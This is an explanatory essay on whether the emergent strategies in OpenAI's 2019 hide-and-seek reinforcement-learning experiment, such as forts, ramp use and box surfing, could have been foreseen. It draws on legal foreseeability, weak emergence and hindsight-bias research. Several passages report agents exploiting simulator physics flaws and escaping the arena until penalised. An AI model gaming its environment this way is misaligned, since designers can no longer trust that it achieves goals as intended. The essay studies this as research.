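# Could the strategies in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments have been foreseen?

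## What was the hide-and-seek experiment, and which strategies appeared?

In September 2019, OpenAI published an experiment in which simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek. A neural network controlled each agent's round body, using what the agent could sense to determine its next action. A team of hiders and a team of seekers shared a virtual arena with loose boxes and ramps. The agents moved aimlessly at first, but over several hundred million games, hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes and seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Eventually, seekers also learned to ride around on top of boxes, which the designers had not expected.

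*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) presented the experiment as evidence that competition under simple rules can lead agents to use tools. The experiment has also become a standard example of AI surprising its developers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a collection of 26 such cases. How surprising it should have been depends a good deal on the details of the game and the training.

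### How the agents learned

The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct moves, to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Over many attempts, training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule stored in a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation.

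More exactly, training adjusts the agents to raise the expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at time step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Baker and colleagues set γ to 0.998, so a reward 96 steps away keeps about 83 per cent of its weight. This matters in hide-and-seek because a hider may have to start carrying boxes long before doing so brings any reward.

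A hider's reward also depends on how well the seekers play, so each side needs an opponent to train against, which self-play provides. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. The opponent is always roughly as strong as the learner because it improves whenever the learner does.

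In OpenAI's version, hiders and seekers all used the same network with the same parameters. The network received each agent's role as an input, and each agent acted only on what it could observe itself. In every episode (one game of hide-and-seek), each player had a 5 per cent chance of using an older version of the network, a common precaution against policies that beat only the latest opponent.

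### The arena and the rules

The games took place in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how solid bodies move and collide. Each episode had 1 to 3 hiders, 1 to 3 seekers, 3 to 9 movable boxes and 2 movable ramps. At least 3 of the boxes were elongated, which made them more useful as walls. There were also rooms and interior walls that no agent could move. The simulator randomised their layout and the starting positions of the agents and objects for each episode, so memorising a sequence of moves would have been of little use.

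Each episode lasted 240 time steps. The first 96 steps (40 per cent) were a preparation phase, when the seekers could not move and the hiders could run away or rearrange the arena. Agents received rewards only during the remaining 144 steps.

Each agent received the positions and velocities of objects and other agents, and the sizes of the boxes, instead of camera images. It received these only for things in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. Thirty range sensors spaced evenly around its body measured the distance to nearby surfaces. Each agent also received the time left in the preparation phase.

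An agent had three kinds of action, and could use all three in the same time step:

- Move: apply a force in the horizontal plane, or a twist to turn around.
- Grab: bind itself to the closest object, for as long as the grab action stays on.
- Lock: fix an object in place, or release one that its own team has locked.

Agents on both teams could grab and lock objects, but only if the objects were in front of them and within a small radius. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it, so the seekers could not move a box that the hiders had locked during the preparation phase. Agents had no action for jumping or climbing. When Baker and colleagues write that a seeker "jumps" into a fort, the seeker has first moved up a ramp to gain height.

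At each step after the preparation phase, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of the seekers' sight, and −1 if a seeker could see even one of them. Every seeker received the opposite. If the seekers had at least one hider in view for 44 of the 144 scored steps, each hider ended the game with 100 − 44 = 56 points and each seeker with −56. Seekers did not have to touch anyone, and the hiders started earning points again as soon as they were all out of view.

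An agent also received a penalty of −10 if it went too far outside the play area, beyond a square 18 metres on a side. The penalty was ten times the size of the reward for a step of successful hiding. Baker and colleagues used it to keep the agents within a reasonable space.

Nothing else earned or lost points, so the agents received no reward for touching, moving or locking objects, for building anything, or for exploring. They learned to use boxes and ramps because doing so changed who could see whom.

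Press accounts describe a slightly different game. In Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, agents can push the walls around, only hiders can lock things, and seekers lose their point if they have found nobody by the end of the round. Benson's *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* also describes movable walls. The paper contradicts these accounts on each point, as does OpenAI's accompanying blog post, in which the walls are immovable and both teams can grab and lock things. These errors matter for predicting what the agents would do, because a game in which seekers cannot lock anything, or in which one late sighting of a hider decides the score, may favour different strategies.

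### Why agents would use a ramp that earns nothing

Ramps earned no reward, so the incentive to use them came from the other team. A few months earlier, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had described the general mechanism in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They imagine a solitary player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the grid, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the puzzle becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

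A best response is the strategy that earns the most against what the opponent is doing now. When the opponent changes strategy, the best response may change too, so the learner faces a new task even though the rules are the same. Once the learner solves that task, the opponent's best response may change in turn, and so on. Leibo and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, a series of tasks that drives learning and that the learners generate for each other.

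In hide-and-seek, a ramp is available from the first game, but a seeker gains little by dragging it across the floor while the hiders are running about in the open. Chasing them works better. Once the hiders are behind a closed ring of locked boxes, chasing no longer helps and the ramp becomes valuable.

An autocurriculum does not always produce new strategies. Leibo and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where two learners can keep adapting to each other forever by cycling through the same three strategies. Learners can also forget how to beat an old strategy, which then comes back. Self-play therefore did not guarantee that hide-and-seek would produce a long series of different strategies.

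### The six phases

Baker and colleagues report six phases, each with its own strategy. The table shows roughly how many episodes had passed when each strategy appeared. The count for surf defence comes from Quanta Magazine, and the others come from the paper.

| Phase | Team that changes | Episodes since the start | Episodes since the previous phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | early in training | – |
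| Fort building | hiders | 25 million | – |
| Ramp use | seekers | 100 million | 75 million |
| Ramp defence | hiders | 110 million | 10 million |
| Box surfing | seekers | 380 million | 270 million |
| Surf defence | hiders | 458 million | 78 million |

In the running and chasing strategy, hiders move away from the seekers and try to get behind walls or objects, while the seekers chase them. Neither team makes much deliberate use of the objects.

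After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began building forts. During the preparation phase, they pushed boxes together or against existing walls and locked them in place to make a closed shelter around themselves. Baker and colleagues illustrate one game with a fort of three boxes and another with a fort of two boxes and a stretch of wall. The hiders often divided the work, each bringing its own box. The seekers had not yet learned how to get past a finished fort.

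The seekers learned ramp use after another 75 million episodes. Once the preparation phase ends, a seeker drags a ramp to the side of the fort, climbs it and drops in among the hiders.

The hiders learned a counter-strategy, ramp defence, in only 10 million episodes. They spend part of the preparation phase moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there, then build their fort a safe distance away. Since only the hiders can unlock what they have locked, the seekers can no longer bring a ramp to the fort.

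After the longest gap in the sequence, the seekers learned box surfing at about 380 million episodes. A seeker drags a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp onto the box, and then, still holding the box, moves it across the floor to the fort and jumps in. This works because of a quirk in how the simulator lets agents move. Quanta Magazine gives a figure of almost 390 million games, which is close to the paper's.

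The last phase, surf defence, began after about 458 million episodes. Before building their shelter, the hiders now locked the ramps and every box they did not need, so the seekers had nothing left to ride. They had only 96 time steps to do all of this. Baker and colleagues found that teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

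Baker and colleagues chose the boundaries between phases themselves, using measurements as well as videos. They tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them were locked at different points in the game. Fort building shows up as a rise in the moving and locking of boxes during the preparation phase, ramp use as more ramp movement afterwards, and surf defence as a further rise in locked boxes. Box surfing shows up as only a slight increase in box movement once the seekers are free. The same shifts appeared in separate training runs that started from different random settings.

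A team that discovered a new strategy did not always start winning. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defence. The researchers thought this was probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before locking everything.

The episode counts are best read as approximate. Baker and colleagues' description of the phases implies that ramp defence took 110 million episodes to appear, but in a separate measurement of training speed they report that the standard set-up took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours of computing to reach it. At that pace, 458 million episodes would take a little under five days. This agrees with what Baker told Benson, that training took five days in all, with around 4,000 games running in parallel.

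The counts also come from agents that started with no knowledge. *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report on virtual training worlds, describes a one-on-one variant played by a pretrained AI model, which already had general knowledge of objects and tools. Each round consisted of five games. The hiders built a shelter by the fourth round, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth.

Not every version of the 2019 game produced six phases. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler arena with one fixed room, two boxes and a single ramp that nobody could lock. The last phase there was ramp defence, which the hiders carried out differently, by pulling the ramp into the room with them and blocking the doors. When the researchers removed the walls from the main arena, they saw four phases. They saw only two when they also reduced each team to one agent.

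Outside the six phases, Baker and colleagues reported that agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulator's physics to gain reward, for instance by pushing a ramp out through a wall. The six phases and these exploits all arose in a game with two kinds of movable object, three kinds of action and a score that depended almost entirely on who could see whom.

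## What does it mean to say that a strategy was foreseeable?

A strategy in hide-and-seek was foreseeable if somebody could have predicted it from what people knew before the agents learned it, whether or not anyone did. If somebody did predict it, the strategy was also foreseen, and there may be a record of the prediction, such as a sentence in the paper or a note from the planning stage. Foreseeability is harder to check, because it depends on reasoning that perhaps nobody ever did.

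A strategy can be foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it. Designers who are busy getting a simulator to work may never list what the agents could do in it, and so may miss something they would have found with an hour's thought. A correct guess also doesn't show that an outcome was foreseeable, since somebody often picks the winning lottery number by luck.

A designer's surprise is fairly weak evidence that a strategy was unforeseeable. Ronald and Sipper (2001), who made surprise part of a test for emergent behaviour, point out that people are easily surprised. They care more about how long the surprise lasts, meaning how hard an observer who knows the design must work to reconcile it with the behaviour. This is a better measure than surprise alone, but it still measures how easily someone can explain a behaviour after seeing it, which is usually easier than predicting it.

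### Kind, particular strategy and timing

Someone who reads the rules of hide-and-seek could make predictions at three levels of detail:

- Kind: the seekers will find some way of using objects to get past a barrier.
- Particular strategy: a seeker will drag a ramp to the hiders' fort, climb it and drop in.
- Timing: the seekers will learn this after about 100 million episodes.

A person can correctly predict the kind of strategy agents will use without knowing the specific strategy or when it will appear. Such a prediction deserves less credit if it is very broad. For example, "The agents will do something with the boxes" is almost certain to come true, but it is of little use to a designer.

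Judges have long had to decide what counts as foreseeable, because someone who carelessly causes an injury is generally liable only if the harm was of a foreseeable kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a House of Lords case, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle went exploring with one of the lamps, and the eight-year-old knocked it into the hole. Paraffin escaped, turned to vapour and exploded, and flames rose about 30 feet. The younger boy fell in and suffered severe burns.

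The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, so the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim. The House of Lords, then the highest court of appeal, allowed it because a child playing with a paraffin lamp might well burn himself, as this boy had. Lord Reid described the lamp as a known source of danger that had behaved unpredictably, and Lord Pearce called the accident "but a variant of the foreseeable". Pearce added that a defendant is not liable for an accident of a different kind from anything he could have foreseen.

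The judges mostly agreed about what had happened but disagreed about what kind of accident it was. Lord Sorn, in the lower court, thought an explosion was a different kind of accident from those one could have expected. Lord Guest, in the House of Lords, thought exploding vapour and burning liquid were two ways of having the same kind of accident. Lord Guest's grouping makes sense because the court had to decide whether the workmen should have taken more care, and leaving one man behind to keep children away would have prevented either accident. A similar standard is useful for hide-and-seek. Predicting the kind of strategy is worthwhile if it would have helped the designers decide what to check or watch for.

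In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000), the same court later held that an event can be foreseeable without being particularly likely. Children had jacked up an abandoned boat to repair it, and it fell on one of them. The council had to pay although it had not foreseen exactly what the children would do. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI also depends on foreseeability. The state alleges that a hacking attack by the company's models was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

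### Four questions to ask about each phase

Whether a strategy was foreseeable also depends on who is predicting. A designer can read in the code how the simulator turns an action into a movement, and can put an agent on top of a box to see what happens. An outside observer has only a written description of the objects, the rules and the reward, and so may be unable to foresee a strategy that the designer could.

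For either of them, four questions help in judging a phase:

1. Do the rules and the physics permit the strategy?
2. Does it pay against what the opponent is doing now?
3. Can this learner stumble on it?
4. Does it show in the written description, or only in the code or a running simulator?

Whether a strategy improves a team's score is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose hiders who run around in the open are visible on half of the 144 scored steps. Their gains and losses cancel out, so they score 0. A fort that hides everyone throughout scores 144. A fort that works in two games out of three, and leaves the hiders in full view throughout the third, still averages 48 points, which is better than running. But this calculation holds only while the seekers cannot get in, so the question has to include the opponent's current strategy.

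A strategy can be permitted and rewarding and still never appear, because the agents do not plan it in advance. They have to do something like it by accident before training can make it more common. Suppose a strategy needs five moves in a row, and an untrained agent has a 1 in 10 chance of making each one. The agent will complete the sequence about once in 100,000 episodes, or 1,000 times in 100 million. If the strategy needs ten such moves, the expected number of successes in 100 million episodes falls to 0.01. Real agents have better odds, since skills they have already learned can make the next accident more likely. Still, the arithmetic shows why a long strategy with no reward along the way is hard to find, and why hundreds of millions of episodes make a difference.

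After agents find a strategy by accident, training also has to change the network so that they repeat it. Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, the amount of experience used for each adjustment of the network. The standard was 64,000 chunks of ten time steps each. Halving it had little effect on how many episodes the agents needed to reach ramp defence, but runs with 16,000 or 8,000 chunks never converged. Because the rules were the same in all of these runs, an observer who knew exactly what they permitted and what would earn reward could still have been wrong about the outcome with the two smallest batch sizes.

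The last of the four questions is what the predictor knew. For example, Baker and colleagues say in their description of the actions that agents move by applying a force to themselves, but they mention that the force works whether or not the agent is on the ground only when they explain box surfing. A designer could have found this in the code before training, but an outside observer would have had to guess it.

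### When only a simulation will do

Even a designer who has all the code may be able to discover some outcomes only by running the system. The philosopher Mark Bedau made this idea precise in *Weak Emergence* (1997), which considers a system made of small parts, with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the system's external conditions, such as its starting state, but only by simulation.

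Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were alive. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a square of four living cells, which never changes. The R pentomino, a pattern of only five cells, grows wildly and throws off debris. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to let it run. It settles down after 1,103 steps.

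Bedau's definition gives the strictest reasonable sense of "unforeseeable" for a computer experiment. It doesn't depend on how clever or well informed the predictor is, because even an ideal calculator would have to simulate the run, though it would do so faster than a person. A stricter definition would reserve the word for things that nobody could predict even with complete information about every part. Nothing in hide-and-seek would meet that definition, because anyone with the code, the random numbers and enough computing power could repeat the run.

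In hide-and-seek, the rule includes both the simulator and the training procedure, and the external conditions include the random numbers. The exact episode at which a strategy appears is a plausible case of weak emergence, but the physical possibility of the same strategy usually is not, because a few lines of reasoning about forces may be enough to show it.

Bedau concedes that most claims of weak emergence, including the one about the R pentomino, are unproven. They rest on nobody having found a shortcut, and somebody may find one. Bedau also points out that people can learn general laws about weakly emergent properties by watching many runs. For example, most random starting patterns in the Game of Life soon produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid. Similarly, a researcher who had watched many trained agents might predict a kind of behaviour from experience, without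 being able to derive it.

Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that a weakly emergent pattern must both require simulation and be compressible, meaning that a much shorter description can capture it. The six phases plausibly meet the second condition, since a few sentences describe what changed over hundreds of millions of games. This condition is helpful because nobody could have predicted a pattern in words if it couldn't be stated briefly.

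### The cost of false predictions

Anyone who lists enough strategies will eventually list the right one. Suppose an observer writes down 50 things that the agents might do, including all five that they end up doing. The other 45 predictions are wrong, and a designer who read the list beforehand would not have known which five to take seriously.

Plausible but false predictions about hide-and-seek are easy to make. For example, the hiders might carry boxes around as movable shields, or spend the preparation phase building a wall of locked boxes around the seeker, who cannot move during that phase. The rules seem to permit the wall, and against a single seeker it looks about as good as a fort. Neither strategy is among the six phases, though Baker and colleagues report that movable shields sometimes emerged instead of more sophisticated strategies when they reduced the randomisation of the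 arena.

So box surfing was foreseeable only if reasoning from the rules leads to it and the same style of reasoning doesn't lead just as easily to a dozen strategies that never appeared. A predictor can be honest about this by attaching probabilities. Giving a strategy a 10 per cent chance is a good prediction if about one in ten of the strategies rated that way appear, but it is a much weaker claim than "I would have expected that".

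### Hindsight bias

Once people know the outcome, they find it hard to keep the rejected candidates in mind. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about the attack on Pearl Harbor that a signal is always "crystal clear" after the event but full of conflicting meanings beforehand. The paper reports three experiments on what is now called hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once one knows it.

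In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. The other four groups also read a final sentence that gave the actual outcome, but each group was given a different one, so three of them received false information.

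Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the passages. The reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

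Being told the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students told of a British victory gave much more weight to a remark that the British officers had learned caution after severe setbacks. Similarly, the phrase about agents applying a force to themselves stands out to someone who has watched a video of box surfing before reading the rules, though it would otherwise be one technical detail among dozens.

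Trying to set the knowledge aside did not help much. In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In the third, students who knew the outcome guessed the answers of students who did not, and the gap was 8.7 points. Anyone who now asks what an outside observer could have predicted in 2019 faces much the same task and should expect to err in the same direction. Warnings may not remove the bias either. *I knew it all along*, a later account of the research, reports that the bias persisted in a 1977 study even when participants had heard about it and been instructed to avoid it.

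Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* covers a 1977 study that is closer to hide-and-seek, because its participants judged the results of scientific experiments. Chen and colleagues also repeated that study, with 608 participants, and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The two failures cast more doubt on the exact size of the bias than on its existence, since researchers have also found it in many other settings, including medical diagnoses and labour disputes.

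It is reasonable to learn from an outcome. Seeing a seeker ride a box is excellent evidence that the simulator allows it, and anyone who sees it should raise their estimate accordingly. But it is a mistake to assume that someone who had not seen it had the same knowledge. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes how, in extreme cases, this can make the past seem free of surprises while people go on to meet many in the future.

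The bias also affects people's memories of their own predictions. In another study Fischhoff describes, people estimated how likely various events were before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had taken place. Since memory tends to err in this direction, a researcher's later admission of surprise deserves more trust than a later claim to have foreseen the result.

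## What did the designers say they expected?

OpenAI's researchers said that the early strategies were roughly what they had expected and that box surfing surprised them. They said this after training, first in September 2019 with the results and most fully two months later. No written forecast from before training is known, so the evidence is what the team remembered and what the game's design suggests.

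### Statements from the team

Baker and colleagues write that they "originally believed" ramp defence, the fourth stage, would be the last, and that they were surprised when two more strategies appeared. This is the most useful statement available because it is a specific forecast that turned out to be wrong.

OpenAI's blog post describes six strategies, "some of which we did not know our environment supported". Not knowing that a move is possible is a more basic gap than doubting that agents will learn it.

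OpenAI doesn't specify in the post which strategies it means. Box surfing is the obvious candidate because it depends on a quirk in how agents move. Surf defence hardly fits, because it needs only the lock action, which the designers had provided and hiders were already using on ramps. The plural "strategies" is probably loose wording. The same post has a section on surprising behaviours, in which agents exploit an environment in ways its builders did not intend. According to Packt Hub, box surfing is one of the examples there, alongside the physics exploits. OpenAI therefore presented box surfing both as one of the six strategies and as something close to a bug.

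Bowen Baker, the paper's first author, said of box surfing, "We were not expecting that to happen," in an interview with Quanta Magazine, and told Benson that it was probably what had surprised the team most. Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019) has another example from Baker, in which some hiders tried to leave the game area until the researchers introduced a penalty for it.

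"Before it happens, you never know," Yi Wu, another of the authors, told Synced about flaws in the simulated physics, adding that systems of this kind always have them. The team watched what the trained agents did and tried to fix the physics when something odd turned up. So Wu expected exploits of some kind, but did not expect to predict which ones.

The evidence that the team foresaw any of the strategies comes mainly from Quanta Magazine. Its reporter writes that the programmers had predicted hiding, chasing and fort building, and that none of the first four strategies surprised them. The table lists the strongest statement about each phase.

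| Phase | What the team reportedly thought | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | predicted it | journalist's paraphrase |
| Fort building | predicted it | journalist's paraphrase |
| Ramp use | not surprised | journalist's paraphrase |
| Ramp defence | not surprised; believed it would be the last stage | journalist's paraphrase; the paper |
| Box surfing | did not expect it | the paper; Baker's own words |
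| Surf defence | surprised that a sixth strategy appeared | the paper |

The last row needs some care because Baker and colleagues mention the two late strategies together, and their surprise may have been almost entirely about the first, seekers riding boxes. Before anyone had seen a seeker do this, the team had no reason to expect hiders to defend against it. Once seekers did, locking the spare boxes may have looked like the natural response.

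### Predicted, or merely not surprising?

The team said only that the two ramp phases did not surprise them, which is a much weaker claim than having predicted them. A designer who thought before training that there was a 30 per cent chance of seekers learning to use ramps would not have been very surprised when they did, but would not have predicted it either, because the designer thought it more likely that they wouldn't.

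Another possibility is that nobody on the team had thought about the question. Because of hindsight bias, a researcher who watched a seeker drag a ramp to a fort might have found the strategy obvious despite never having thought of it before.

Even "predicted" is weaker evidence than it looks, because Quanta Magazine does not quote anyone as saying it. A researcher may have listed behaviours that the team had discussed while planning the game, or may only have agreed, when the reporter asked, that forts were the sort of thing one would expect. Quanta would have written the same sentence in either case. It is also unclear whether the team thought that the agents *would* build forts or only that they *might*.

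Baker told Benson that box surfing surprised the team most, which implies that other things also surprised it, but less. These may have been the physics exploits, which Benson describes next, or they may have included one of the earlier strategies.

The team said several times, in its own words, that it had not expected box surfing, but the only evidence that it predicted the first phases is one article's paraphrase. The paraphrase is plausible, because people who build a hide-and-seek game with movable boxes would probably think of forts, but it doesn't show how confident the team was.

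### When the team thought training was over

The word "originally" does not specify when the team formed its belief about ramp defence. The team may have held it before training began, or somebody may have formed it after watching the first four phases.

Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers suspected after the fourth phase that the program had run its course. *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules*, a TechCrunch report republished by the World Economic Forum, similarly says the team thought this was maybe the end. Even if these accounts are right, they don't show that anyone had foreseen ramp defence, because the researchers could have expected none of the four strategies and still guessed that there wouldn't be a fifth.

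Synced gives a slightly different stage as the one the team thought was the last, when hiders learned to build sturdier forts out of elongated boxes. The accounts probably don't really conflict. Synced combines the main arena with the simpler one, which had a single room and ramp. In the main arena, ramp defence ended with the hiders building a fort, so a journalist could reasonably describe it as either a strategy against ramps or a better fort. In all of these accounts, box surfing proved the team wrong.

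The belief would have seemed correct for some 270 million more episodes, until box surfing appeared. Synced reports that training to the final stage took three to four days on 16 graphics processors and 4,000 ordinary ones, a little less than the five days Baker gave elsewhere. At those speeds, the gap lasted between two and three days. Anyone checking on the agents then would have seen hiders locking ramps and seekers failing to find a counter. Still, nobody on the team was certain enough to stop the training.

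### What the team had already seen

According to the contributions note in Baker and colleagues' paper, the team built the final environment only after getting first results on tool use and on agents progressing from one skill to the next. So when the researchers said that the early phases did not surprise them, they may have been comparing the main game with earlier runs.

Someone who has seen agents learn to use ramps in one arena needs very little insight to expect it in the next. That would be a good way to make a prediction, but it differs from working out a strategy from the rules, and an outside observer could not have made a prediction this way.

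Earlier runs might also explain the team's mistake. In the simpler arena, ramp defence is the last phase. If the team's first results came from something like this arena, they would naturally have expected the main game to stop at the same point. Synced's account, in which forts of elongated boxes appeared as the environments became more complex, fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Hiders in the simpler arena took the only ramp inside with them, so the seekers had nothing left to climb. But in the main arena, hiders locked the ramps out in the open, where seekers could not move them but could still walk up them.

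The researchers also changed the rules in response to what agents did. By Baker's account, they added the heavy penalty for leaving the play area because hiders had been escaping. The published rules therefore partly reflect problems the team had already met. A reader who sees the penalty can guess that agents would otherwise run away, but the designers had to learn this by watching the agents.

### How far to trust the statements

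Seven people signed the blog post, but Baker gave most of the interviews about what the team expected. Baker's answers and the paper both use "we", so disagreements within the team may not be visible. For example, one of the seven could have suggested that a seeker might ride on a box, and nobody would have had a reason to mention it later.

The researchers had an incentive to emphasise their surprise, and perhaps to remember it as greater than it was. They wanted to show that competition can produce behaviour that nobody designed, and a strategy that they had missed themselves is an especially good example. Quanta Magazine reports that they saw the unexpected behaviours as proof that their system could discover tasks beyond what was expected. People usually find it a little embarrassing to admit that they did not see something coming, which is one reason to believe them, but that reason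 is weaker when the surprise supports their case.

Even so, Baker and colleagues were probably surprised. Saying so was unflattering, because it meant they did not know what their own simulator allowed. They also report a wrong expectation about a variant of the game that involves protecting food, so their most famous result was not the only one for which they admitted this kind of mistake. Their account stayed the same in the paper, the blog post and interviews over two months, although this is weaker evidence than matching statements from independent witnesses would be.

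Some press coverage overstated the surprise. OpenAI had written that it did not know its environment supported some of the strategies. Packt Hub reported that the environment did not support them, which cannot be right, because the agents used them there. The Sociable quotes OpenAI's description of box surfing as one of several "unexpected and surprising behaviors", then says the agents broke the simulated laws of physics and won in ways the programmers had never thought of. But box surfing follows the simulator's laws, and if Quanta Magazine is right about forts, the programmers had thought of some of the ways the agents won.

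Baker's personal web page, *Hide_and_seek* (2019), lists eight outlets that covered the work, including TechCrunch, Synced and New Scientist. The remark Benson repeats from the New Scientist article compares the experiment with human evolution and does not concern what the team expected. An invited talk at a 2019 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, also covered the results. Its abstract, NeurIPS's *Multi-Agent Interaction and Online Optimization in RL*, describes "multiple distinct rounds of emergent strategy" without identifying which of them the speaker or the team had expected.

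The forecasts the researchers published in 2019 were about later experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted in its post that agents would learn skills that transfer better to new tasks once environments became more diverse. Readers can check that prediction against later results. A similar prediction about the main game, dated before training, would settle much of the uncertainty about the first four phases.

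### Evidence from the design of the game

In one respect, the designers' choices are better evidence of what they expected than their memories are, because people can't unconsciously revise the rules of a game after learning the result. Some of those choices make little sense unless the designers had certain strategies in mind.

The preparation phase is the clearest sign of what the designers expected. OpenAI explains that it gives hiders a chance "to run away or change their environment", which is what hiders do in the first two phases of strategy. The locking rule also suggests that the designers expected forts, because it stops seekers from unlocking what hiders have locked and taking a fort apart. Their decision to include elongated boxes in every game suggests the same.

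The ramps suggest that the designers thought agents might climb, since a ramp has little other obvious use in a game about seeing over and around things. According to Quanta Magazine, the boxes were too high for agents to get onto without one. Quanta also describes the project's aim as observing how competition would drive the agents to find and use tools, which suggests that the designers considered this kind of tool use possible.

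There is less evidence that the designers had ramp defence in mind. They let agents lock ramps in the main arena but not in the simpler one, but they may simply have applied one locking rule to every movable object.

Designers may also provide a tool without expecting anyone to learn to use it. OpenAI trained other agents in the hide-and-seek environment using count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in before. These agents moved the objects around with no apparent purpose, while the agents that competed built shelters. Boxes and locks alone did not lead to forts, so the designers also needed to be right about what competition would do. The project's general hypothesis was about this effect of competition. According to a press report reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Learned To Use Tools After Nearly 500 Million Games*, the researchers were testing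 whether competition in a virtual world would "give rise to much more sophisticated artificial intelligence". They must have thought there was a fair chance that it would, but people also run experiments when they are unsure of the answer.

The note on contributions also limits this evidence. The final environment came after the first results on tool use, so the designers may have kept or adjusted some objects because earlier agents had already used them in interesting ways. If the ramps were among those objects, their inclusion would reflect behavior the team had already observed rather than a prediction.

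Nothing in the design suggests that anyone had thought of box surfing. The boxes seem to be meant for building, and seekers would need to be able to grab them anyway to pull apart a fort that the hiders had forgotten to lock. The designers could have prevented surfing by letting agents push themselves along only when they were on the ground. They might have left out this restriction because they never thought of a seeker on a moving box, or because they did and saw no harm in it. The rules would be the same in either case, so the team's own statements are better evidence of whether they foresaw box surfing.

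## Could running, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence have been predicted from the rules?

An outside observer could probably have predicted most of what happened in the first four phases, though not with certainty and not in every detail. Each strategy is a best response to what the other team was doing at the time, and the rules supply the reason for it:

1. Hiders lose points when a seeker sees them, so they get out of sight.
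2. Boxes block sight, and hiders can lock them before the seekers can move, so hiders build forts.
3. A ramp is the only object that lifts an agent over a wall, so seekers fetch one.
4. Hiders can lock ramps too, so they put the ramps out of use.

Someone reasoning in advance might not have picked these strategies over the alternatives, even though this chain is easy to write down now.

### Running and chasing

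The reward depends only on who can see whom. Once the preparation phase ends, getting out of sight one step sooner raises each hider's score by 2, because the hider gains a point for that step instead of losing one. Running away and chasing both require only the move action.

The rules describe a cone of vision but no limit on its range. A hider across an open floor is therefore as visible as one next to the seeker, and moving away helps only if there is something to get behind. An observer who noticed this would have predicted that hiders would head for walls and corners, which is closer to what they did than running away.

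Agents are almost certain to find this strategy. Even when they move at random, they keep passing in and out of each other's view, so from the first game their rewards vary and training can use the differences.

Tag is a simpler pursuit game than hide-and-seek, and its best strategy is easy to work out from the rules: the pursuer turns straight towards the evader, and the evader turns straight away. In a 1994 experiment, described in *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, Reynolds evolved steering programs for pairs of simulated vehicles playing tag on an empty plane. Each program's score was the share of a 25-step game that it spent not being "it". The first programs were random, and competition alone moved their play towards the best strategy.

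The early stages would have been much harder to predict. In one of Reynolds's runs, pursuers that drove in circles did well for a while because they covered a lot of ground and many of their opponents were wandering aimlessly. Similarly, in the first phase of hide-and-seek, someone could have predicted the chasing with great confidence, but not the clumsy behaviour that came before it.

### Fort building

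A hider behind a corner is safe only until a seeker comes round it, but a closed barrier hides the team from every side. The rules give hiders everything they need to build one: at least three boxes (some of them long), 96 steps without interference, and a lock that the seekers can't undo. A fort that hides the whole team for all 144 scored steps earns each hider +144, the maximum.

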